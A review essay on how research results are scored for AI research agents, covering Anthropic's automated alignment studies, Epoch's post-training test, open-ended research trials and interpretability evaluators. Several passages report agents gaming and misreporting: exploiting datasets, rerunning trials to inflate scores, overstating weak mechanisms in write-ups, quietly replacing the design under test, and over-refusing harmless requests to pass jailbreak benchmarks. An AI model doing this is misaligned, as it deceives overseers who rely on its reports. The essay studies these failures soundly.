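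For each task, the researchers ran 100 paired trials. In each trial, a language model proposed 20 rules and a random generator proposed another 20. Three verifiers then screened the same rules. The weakest did minimal screening, the middle one checked all the task's constraints, and the strictest added a test under worst-case conditions. From each group of 20, the system picked the passing rule with the best training score and tested it once on held-out problems. The researchers predicted that the language model's advantage over the random generator would grow as the verifier became stricter.

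Stricter verifiers did not significantly increase the advantage in either task. In scheduling, it was 0.28 with the weakest verifier and 0.38 with the strictest, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). In the vehicle task, it fell from 0.10 to 0.06, a statistically significant drop. False negatives explain some of that drop. In one trial, the worst-case test rejected a rule that would have scored 0.524 on the held-out problem, and the rule that replaced it scored zero.

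The experiment was a weak test of the general claim, because the verifiers rarely changed which rule was chosen. The weakest and middle verifiers picked the same rule from the language model's proposals in all 100 scheduling trials and in 99 of the 100 vehicle trials. The rule with the best training score nearly always satisfied the constraints, so rejecting lower-scoring rules had no effect. Even the strictest verifier changed the choice in only 14 scheduling trials and 23 vehicle trials. It picked the better rule in 10 of those 14 scheduling trials, but in only one of the 23 vehicle trials.

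A preliminary check had already shown that the verifiers were similar on the vehicle task. Of 310 test rules, most of them random, the weakest verifier rejected 34.8% and the strictest 36.1%. The choice of outcome is another weakness, because a stricter verifier could improve the winners from both groups equally and leave the language model's advantage unchanged.

The proposer, a model with half a billion parameters, was also very weak. The best of its 20 rules lost to the best of 20 random ones about half the time. A verifier can select only from the rules it is given. When Chen and colleagues combined the two groups of scheduling rules, the held-out score rose by 1.52, whereas replacing the middle verifier with the strictest had raised it by about 0.10. They did this analysis after seeing the results, and combining the groups brought no clear benefit in the vehicle task.

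The study is reasonable evidence that extra checks add little when the leading candidates already pass and the proposer has few good ideas. It does not test a strong proposer whose plausible mistakes the evaluator often accepts. The acceptance formula predicts that a stricter evaluator would help most in that case.

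## Is a good evaluator enough for AI research agents, and do they need one?

A research agent can do far more than a small language model guessing at scheduling rules. It can read the literature, write code, run an experiment, check the training logs to find out why it failed, and try again. In two studies by researchers at Anthropic, such agents beat human researchers at raising a numerical score. It is less clear whether agents succeed whenever they have such a score, or whether they can do good research without one.

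### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. This is a central problem in *alignment* research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers study it by using a small language model to represent the human and a larger one to represent the advanced system. The small model, or teacher, labels examples, many of them incorrectly, and the larger model, or student, trains on those labels. *Weak-to-strong supervision* aims to find a training method that makes the student much better than its teacher.

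In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine research agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The agents' score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

Here the best accuracy is what the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. If a new method brings the student to 65%, the method's PGR is 0.25.

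Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a total cost of about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, first uses a probe to look for a direction in the student's activations that separates better answers from worse ones, without using any correct labels. It then trains the student with more weight on examples where the probe and the teacher agree.

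The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the researchers worked far fewer hours and only tuned existing methods. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data were not really held out, and part of the 0.97 may reflect luck or overfitting to one dataset.

Results on new data are therefore more informative. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. This was a weak test because they tried only one method and one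 simple way of extracting the model's preferences, but they also think the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of particular datasets and models.

Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point helped a lot. Without one, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their best score was a little under three times the researchers'. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas may make up for a lack of *research taste*, a sense of which ideas are likely to work. That is plausible for this problem, where each training run took less than two hours and the score showed which ideas had worked, but less so where each idea takes months to test.

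Wen and colleagues call a research problem *outcome-gradable* if a measured result shows whether an attempt succeeded, without anyone judging the reasoning behind it. They say most of today's alignment research is not outcome-gradable. For problems that are, they argue that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can hill-climb without overfitting.

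The researchers' own experience supports the argument. They built three datasets and worked hard to make them difficult to exploit. The agents still found ways to score well on the mathematics and coding data without solving the intended problem, so the researchers used only the preference data for the main search. They detected and disqualified the exploits but had not predicted any of them.

Anthropic hopes that progress on weak-to-strong supervision will eventually help with problems that are not outcome-gradable. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train models to judge vaguer things, such as how well Claude plans a research project. The second-best method did poorly on coding, which suggests that the agents have not found such a method yet.

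### Building a score from several benchmarks

A second study, from August 2026, showed how much a good evaluation can involve. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to *jailbreaks* (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score.

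Each failure had three to five test sets, most of them from public benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the new method covered:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on the third has an ordinary average of 60%, but a geometric mean of 20%. A method that brings no improvement on even one benchmark scores zero overall.

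A model can also become harmless by losing its useful abilities, so a separate program tested every trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions, and rejected methods that clearly damaged any of these abilities. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. As a final test, they used Petri, a tool in which a language model invents difficult conversations for the trained model and scores its worst behaviour.

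The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's short account of the study. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating. Most of the 39 were reruns of the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and none became a reported result.

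The check on general abilities could miss a drop of more than 10 percentage points because each test had only 200 to 300 questions. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in general abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

Raising the score also brought little extra safety beyond a certain point. For deception, the researchers used Petri to test four methods from different parts of the ranking, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is worst. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom of the ranking 8.1, one near the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Four methods per failure are too few to show exactly where the benefit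 levels off, but one would expect this pattern when selecting on an imperfect proxy.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's account highlights deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But the 85% is an average over the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average over all six human proposals. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

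The conditions were unequal too. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down a method and could not test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The geometric mean also penalizes untested ideas, because one benchmark without improvement reduces the score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the abilities check and scored above zero. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer test is whether human ideas help the agents. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

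In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger model Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This result is more encouraging than the April trial on a production model. However, the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so the 65% is not an independent test.

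### Why one benchmark was not enough

The agents' methods generalized only when the score combined several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimize a single prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%. The negative figure means the trained model did worse than the original.

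The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimizing for a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on the first team's benchmark, 24% on the second's and 79% on the third's. But when they ran each team's winning method on the jailbreak tests that team had not optimized for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

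A model can also score well on a benchmark of only harmful requests by refusing everything, so the researchers rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On the benchmark StrongREJECT, the rejected methods closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the accepted ones. The worst model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%. Without this check, the agents would probably have reported the rejected methods as their best results.

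These benchmarks are all fast, repeatable and easy to run, but each one alone was a poor measure of the failure it was supposed to represent. Combining several helps because a trick that works on one often fails on the others. But researchers have to build the benchmarks first, and Chen and colleagues point out that rare or newly discovered failures may have none.

### When a score does not lead to a discovery

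The agents in both Anthropic studies could find large improvements with short experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models had to invent a new method for *post-training*, the stage that follows a language model's initial training. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and a strong existing method to beat.

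GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's method produced none. Sol's share is 35% under a more generous assessment, but that figure doesn't account for how much its method slowed training. Sol also seems to have got its improvement by copying older methods.

Both models could run experiments and measure the scores, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain these results. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look better by chance. Their reasoning shows that they had identified this as a source of inflated results. Their write-ups then presented mechanisms that had little effect as important, so people had to check everything.

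Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, but neither fully matched its results. Astra did best, using a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

So far the test covers only one paper, and the standard is demanding because SDPO is an idea that worked, and the comparison leaves out the ideas that human researchers tried without success. Still, the result shows that a proposer can be too weak to make good use of an available evaluator, as happened with AlphaEvolve on the Erdős discrepancy problem. Different starting points probably explain much of the contrast with the April study. There, the researchers' best weak-to-strong method had recovered less than a quarter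 of the gap, which left plenty of room for simple ideas, while Epoch's agents had to improve on a method that was already strong.

### Research questions without a score

Many research questions have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions, using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS but not yet made public. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was designed for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and additional money for GPUs. The original authors then graded the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference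 submission.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including literature reviews, repairs to broken GPU environments and hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses were similar to the authors' own. But they tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and dropped each hypothesis as soon as a result was disappointing.

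The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six statistics based on the tabular model's internal workings, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. The author who graded this paper called the conclusion a "huge leap". Each agent used less than half of its budget for model calls.

The agents could get feedback by asking a separate copy of the model to review their drafts. Across fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms included many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it listed the most serious ones alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed a different experiment.

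Kirgis and colleagues see signs of a gap between the ability to produce research and the ability to judge it. If AI reviews were reliable, they could serve as an evaluator for training better research agents. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing whether the reviewer is reliable would require giving it good papers as well.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But the faults were obvious, and a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all of the same failures.

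Similar problems appeared with earlier models. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to take a machine-learning idea to a paper, three of which failed. In one, an agent had to combine two existing systems for planning. When training ran into time limits with 1% of the steps done, the agent replaced the design with a simpler, standard one that left out the idea being tested, so the new code could not test the researchers' hypothesis even if it ran correctly.

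Outside checks are rare in this kind of automated research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out some or all of the research process. Of the developers, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems could repeat the cycle of experiment and revision on their own. Only one of them had an externally validated check within that cycle, and that system predates language-model agents.

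### Can models judge research ideas?

If no program can score a research idea, a language model might judge it instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Experienced researchers chose the better proposal in each pair, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. *TASTE* kept only labels the researchers felt strongly confident about, and estimates that a human expert would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the original test, agreed 60% of the time.

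Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the standard error is about five percentage points, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance. Newer models have not improved on this. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored close to chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

The labels record which proposal experts preferred. Nobody carried out both proposals to see which one worked, so the labels are not ground truth. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* also objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. A model that disagrees with the experts could occasionally be right, but scores near chance give little reason to think this happens often.

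*IdeaTaste* (2026) measured how closely more than 90,000 proposals, written by six language models based on the literature up to 2025, matched papers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals below the real papers, especially on likelihood of success. Proposals unlike any human paper did worst, which suggests they were weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

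This makes it harder to rely on trying many ideas where experiments are slow. In the weak-to-strong study, a bad idea used a few hours of computing before it was scored and found to be bad. Without a score, an expert has to read each proposal, and experts' time is much scarcer than computing time.

### Is the gap growing?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. Such a gap would follow from Wei's verifier's law, which holds that tasks are easier to train on when a program can score them.

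Alternatively, judgement may be part of general capability and improve with it. The best evidence for this comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which separates judgement from coding ability. In its eight AI research tasks, the model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent implements the experiments. The paper compares each model with the best human attempt at each task, chosen from those of 24 experts who worked with the same coding agent.

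The main measure is how much compute experts and models need to reach the same result. If an expert needs 40 GPU-hours and a model needs 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

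The speed-up depends on the measure. Relative to the experts, the models' final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. More importantly, Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and a graded score. Their results show that models have become good at one real form of judgement, deciding which experiment to run next when a number shows whether the last one helped. These tasks are on the verifiable side of the supposed chasm.

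OpenAI's October results in mathematics are some evidence that skills can transfer, since the model often wrote good proofs without a formal checker. But a prose proof still has to meet a strict standard of correctness, which a model can check each step against. There is no comparable standard for deciding whether six failed statistics are enough to abandon a research direction.

Current evidence establishes the gap fairly well, but not that it is growing. Newer models did no better in the TASTE rerun, which counts against the idea that judgement automatically improves with capability, though 92 pairs are too few to measure a trend precisely. Kirgis and colleagues tested models from only one period, and they plan to repeat their experiment with newer models and more papers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities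 on the verifiable side are also getting harder to measure.

How much the gap matters in practice depends on how much research is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much is hill-climbing on well-defined objectives. If most of it is hill-climbing, agents could greatly speed up AI development while remaining poor at open-ended research. Anthropic expects alignment research to involve more vague problems than capabilities research does, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly.

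## Which interpretability tasks can be scored with labelled data or by running the model?

Some interpretability tasks already have a score that an agent could try to improve. Researchers can compare a probe's predictions with labels, disable parts of a model and measure how its output changes, or calculate from the weights how a model will behave. The first two methods work on large language models. Calculating from the weights gives stronger guarantees, but so far only for very small or untrained networks.

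### Probes and labelled data

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., January 2026) describes probes that detect users asking Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations that Gemini already computes, so they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read each prompt. Security experts labelled many of the example prompts as attacks or harmless questions, and the evaluator counts a probe's mistakes on prompts outside the probe's training data.

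Very few users are attackers, so if a probe flagged even 1% of ordinary prompts, most of its flags would be false alarms. The main metric therefore weights false alarms on ordinary prompts at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2.

The researchers also had AlphaEvolve search for better probe designs. They scored each design by multiplying each of its validation error rates by a weight and taking the largest result. The weights came from an earlier set and included 200 for false alarms on short ordinary prompts, 40 for false alarms on long ones and 4 for missed attacks. If a probe flags 0.1% of short ordinary prompts and 0.4% of long ones, and misses 10% of attacks, its weighted errors are 20%, 16% and 40%. Its score is then 40%, and only catching more attacks would improve it.

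The seed program was an *attention probe*, which calculates a score and a weight for each token in the prompt and outputs the weighted average of the scores. In a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, one harmful sentence can have little effect on this average. An attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88% of the attacks in long ones. The researchers addressed this by using the highest token score instead of an average. AlphaEvolve found the same solution early in its run, and its final design missed 5% of these attacks.

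AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half of the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect probe. On the paper's main metric the gain was smaller, with error falling from 3.53% to 2.53%. The human design the researchers selected for further experiments had an error of 2.64%. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. When they resampled these results, the two designs tied, with the human design winning 51% of the time.

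Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early drop in AlphaEvolve's validation error came from random starting points that happened to suit the metric. Across all the designs, choosing the best of 100 starting points instead of a typical one reduced test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, close to the one-point difference between the attention probe and AlphaEvolve's design. To reduce the noise, they had the evaluator train each candidate from several starting points.

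The test was not completely independent either, because the search's validation data included some long prompts from the final evaluation. The design also did well on public datasets with a different model, which the researchers find reassuring. Those results are weak evidence about long prompts, because a plain attention probe did equally well on the same datasets.

Kramár and colleagues recommend this kind of search for safety problems that researchers can express as improving one or a few numbers. They advise starting with a short run, checking its results on measures the search does not optimize, and fixing the evaluator before running longer. They warn that this takes a lot of work.

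Labelled data is a good evaluator for probes. The researchers stored Gemini's activations on disk, so they could train and test new probe designs without running Gemini again, and the score is graded rather than pass/fail. The score's validity depends on which prompts are in the test set. A simple linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones, so a test with only short prompts would have hidden the failure on long ones. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that Gemini uses the information the probe detects, which is a minor limitation for filtering attacks but a serious one for claims about how Gemini works.

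### Circuits and interventions

To find out which components a model uses, researchers have to intervene. They test a proposed circuit by *ablating* everything outside it, which means replacing those components' activations with values that should carry no information about the task. They then measure how much of the behaviour remains. For the sentence about Mary and John, the measure *m* could be how strongly GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John". A common definition of faithfulness is

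F = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none)),

where m(full) is the result for the intact model, m(circuit) is the result when only the circuit is left intact, and m(none) is the result when everything is ablated. If these are 4, 3 and 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 3/4, or 75%.

The full model always has a faithfulness of 100%, so the aim is to find a small circuit with high faithfulness. *Automated circuit discovery* methods search for such a circuit. ACDC, a method from 2023, starts at the model's output and works backwards, ablating one connection at a time and permanently removing those whose ablation hardly changes the result. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between components, so the search takes a great many runs.

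*Attribution patching* is a faster method that estimates the effect of every ablation at once. For a single activation *a* with replacement value *a′*, the estimated effect is

(a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a.

If the replacement is 0.5 lower and *m* rises by 2 for each unit of *a*, the ablation should lower *m* by about 1. One backward pass gives this slope for every activation, so ranking all the connections takes about as much compute as a few runs of the model. The estimate can be poor if the slope changes between *a* and *a′*.

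The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares these methods on the same models and tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used MIB, describes the scoring. Participants submit either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component. MIB plots faithfulness against circuit size and measures the area under the curve, so a method scores higher if even its small circuits are faithful.

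Faithfulness can exceed 100% if a circuit leaves out components that suppress the behaviour. Such a circuit does the task better than the model, which makes it a worse description of the model. MIB therefore has a second score that measures how far the faithfulness curve is from 100% in either direction.

In MIB's first results, the best methods for finding circuits were versions of attribution patching and methods that train a mask to decide which connections to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that, in the later competition, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well. Both techniques should help if the individual importance scores are noisy.

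MIB's second track tests claims about where a model stores an intermediate result. Suppose a researcher thinks certain activations record whether an addition needs a carry. The evaluator runs the model on 12 + 9, which needs one, and copies those activations into a run on 12 + 3, which doesn't. If the claim is right, the model should answer 25 instead of 15. The evaluator repeats this with many pairs of sums, and the score is the percentage for which the model gives the predicted answer. In MIB's first results, a method that learned from examples of such swaps did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than the original activations.

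### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Researchers can replace an ablated activation with zero, an average over many sentences, or the value from one other sentence. They can replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along particular connections, and they can do so at every word or only at some. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examined three published circuits, including the one for Mary and John, and found that small, reasonable-looking changes to these choices often altered the faithfulness score significantly.

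The formula shows one way this can happen. In the example, m(none) was 0 because the fully ablated model scored both names equally. If the replacement activations instead come from the same sentence with the names swapped, the fully ablated model will score "John" higher, and m(none) will be −4. Even if the circuit's result stays at 3, its faithfulness rises from 75% to 7/8, or about 88%.

The circuit also has a different task under each ablation. Swapping the names preserves the information the two sentences share, such as that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing activations with zeros removes this shared information too, so the circuit has to do more. A faithfulness score therefore has a clear meaning only if the ablation method is stated.

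This weakens an otherwise convenient evaluator. Faithfulness is a graded score that takes seconds to compute on a small model and needs no human judgement once the prompts and the ablation are fixed. But a search that optimizes it will find a circuit suited to one particular ablation. Scoring the final circuit with a different ablation would be a sensible acceptance test. Even then, high faithfulness shows only that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on the tested prompts, not what each component does.

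### Compact proofs

Probe accuracy and faithfulness both depend on a sample of inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this idea on small models trained to output the largest number in a list. With four numbers from 1 to 64, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. Running the model on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of how it works and would be infeasible for a language model.

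An explanation can make the proof shorter. Suppose the model pays most attention to the largest number in the list and then copies it to the output. A program can check from the weights how reliably the model does each step. In simplified terms, the program then only needs to find the worst case for each pair of largest number and closest rival, and there are at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A verifier program takes the model's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. The explanation is better if this minimum is closer to the true accuracy, or if the proof takes less computation. If the explanation is wrong, the minimum will be low or the proof long, but the guarantee will still hold.

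This is the closest that interpretability comes to a proof checker. As in Lean, a small trusted procedure checks work from an untrusted person or research agent. It improves on Lean by giving a graded score, whereas Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. The theorem is also easy to state correctly, since it only concerns one model's accuracy on a defined set of inputs.

The experiments supported the idea. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that greater understanding led to more efficient proofs, and that the guaranteed minimum could be used to grade how faithful an explanation was. But the models were single-layer, attention-only transformers. The researchers also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about how the model copies the chosen number to its output, and the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insights.

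The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is that small errors without any pattern add up. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which moves the model's preference for the right answer up or down by 0.1. If the directions are random, the total will typically be about 1, because most of the effects cancel. A proof has to allow for all 100 pointing the wrong way, which gives a total of 10. If the model prefers the right answer by 5 before these effects are counted, it will almost always be correct, but the proof can't guarantee it.

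### Matching random sampling

One way around this obstacle is to ask for an accurate estimate instead of a guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, centres its research on this approach. In an early example, *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) set out to estimate the average probability that a model gives to the right answer on the same task of finding the largest number.

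ARC uses random sampling as the baseline for judging an estimate. If you estimate a model's average output by running it on *N* random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by *N*. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that a good explanation should allow an estimate at least as accurate, using no more compute than those *N* runs. ARC conjectures that every network has such an explanation, and that it doesn't need to be much longer than the list of the network's weights.

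The estimate also has to be *mechanistic*, meaning that it is derived from the network's structure, not generalized from examples. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs, but a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output near 0. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. In a mechanistic estimate, only those 100 inputs count as 1s unless there is an explanation for why the others should behave the same way.

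An explanation tested on a single fixed question could just contain the answer. ARC therefore fixes part of the network's input at random and asks for the average output over the rest of the input. The estimate has to match sampling on average over many such questions, and a short explanation can't contain all the answers.

The practical reason for this work is that sampling is very bad at measuring rare events. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions are all true, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10^-18, so observing it would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate their probabilities separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them.

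This standard has two weaknesses as an evaluator. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so people have to judge whether a method qualifies. An explanation may also be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC accepts this because its goal is an algorithm that can use the explanation. A research agent could fully meet this standard without improving anyone's understanding of the model.

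### Models with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The best-studied ones read a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these models has ten parameters and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to find the smaller one. It compares *a*₀*x*₀ with *a*₁*x*₁, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the inputs and *a*₀ and *a*₁ depend on the region the inputs fall in. In all but two regions, its answer is always right. In those two, *a*₀ and *a*₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, which slightly tilts the line where the answer changes. The model is wrong only in the thin wedge between this line and the correct one. The wedge contains about 1 in 13,000 inputs (1 in 2π × 2,048), which is very close to the measured error rate. Estimating the error rate this precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands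 of runs.

A model with 32 parameters takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

ARC's researchers cannot yet calculate the accuracy of a trained 432-parameter model as efficiently as sampling can measure it, and ARC would consider doing so a major breakthrough. The model reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out that five of its 16 hidden neurons keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one of the inputs. They used this idea to build a somewhat larger network by hand, with an accuracy of 99%. But most of the trained model's remaining neurons have many connections, and the approximation errors grow too large for the researchers to calculate its accuracy efficiently.

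ARC's score shows that the explanation of those five neurons is still incomplete, even though many readers would find it convincing and the hand-built network seems to confirm it. A research agent that tends to overstate its results, as the models in Epoch's test did, would benefit from an evaluator this strict.

A single estimate could be accurate by luck, so ARC recommends averaging the error over many versions of a model, made by adding noise to its weights or retraining it from different random seeds.

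### Larger networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and replaces negative results with zero. If a neuron's value before this replacement follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average afterwards is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by 0.06.

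ARC's algorithm does a more elaborate version of this calculation for the whole network. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs and estimates the averages, variances and more complicated correlations of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. For a given accuracy, the algorithm takes time proportional to the network's width, while sampling takes time proportional to the square of the width.

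ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of its method beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. They often took longer to run, because the researchers had not optimized the code for real hardware. The method relies on the weights being random, and training can make important some complicated correlations that the algorithm currently ignores.

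| Evaluator | Largest model mentioned here | How a poor candidate could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on labelled data | Gemini 2.5 Flash | The test data lack the inputs on which it fails |
| Circuit faithfulness | Language models with up to 8 billion parameters, in MIB | It suits one type of ablation |
| Compact proof | One-layer transformer | It can't, if the verifier is correct |
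| Mechanistic estimate, trained network | 32 parameters | By luck, if tested on only one network |
| Mechanistic estimate, random network | About 330,000 weights | By luck, if tested on only one network |

GPT-2 small is nearly 300,000 times as large as the 432-parameter model that ARC can't yet explain by its own standard. The random networks are bigger but untrained, so they contain no learned mechanism to discover.

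### A public contest

In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited anyone to improve on these estimates for random networks. ARC encouraged participants to use language models, saying that it now looked possible to make progress on some of its core problems by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics". The score was the squared error within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. Participants could use any method, including sampling, although ARC expected the best methods to be mechanistic.

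The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. jamesrahenry, a participant who finished 133rd of 311, reports in *predicting a network without running* that the best published methods relied on clever sampling. One of these methods, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), replaced random inputs with a fixed set spread very evenly in all directions. Its score was 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling on the 50 public test networks. The method improved estimation without requiring insight into any particular network, since it used the same inputs for all of them.

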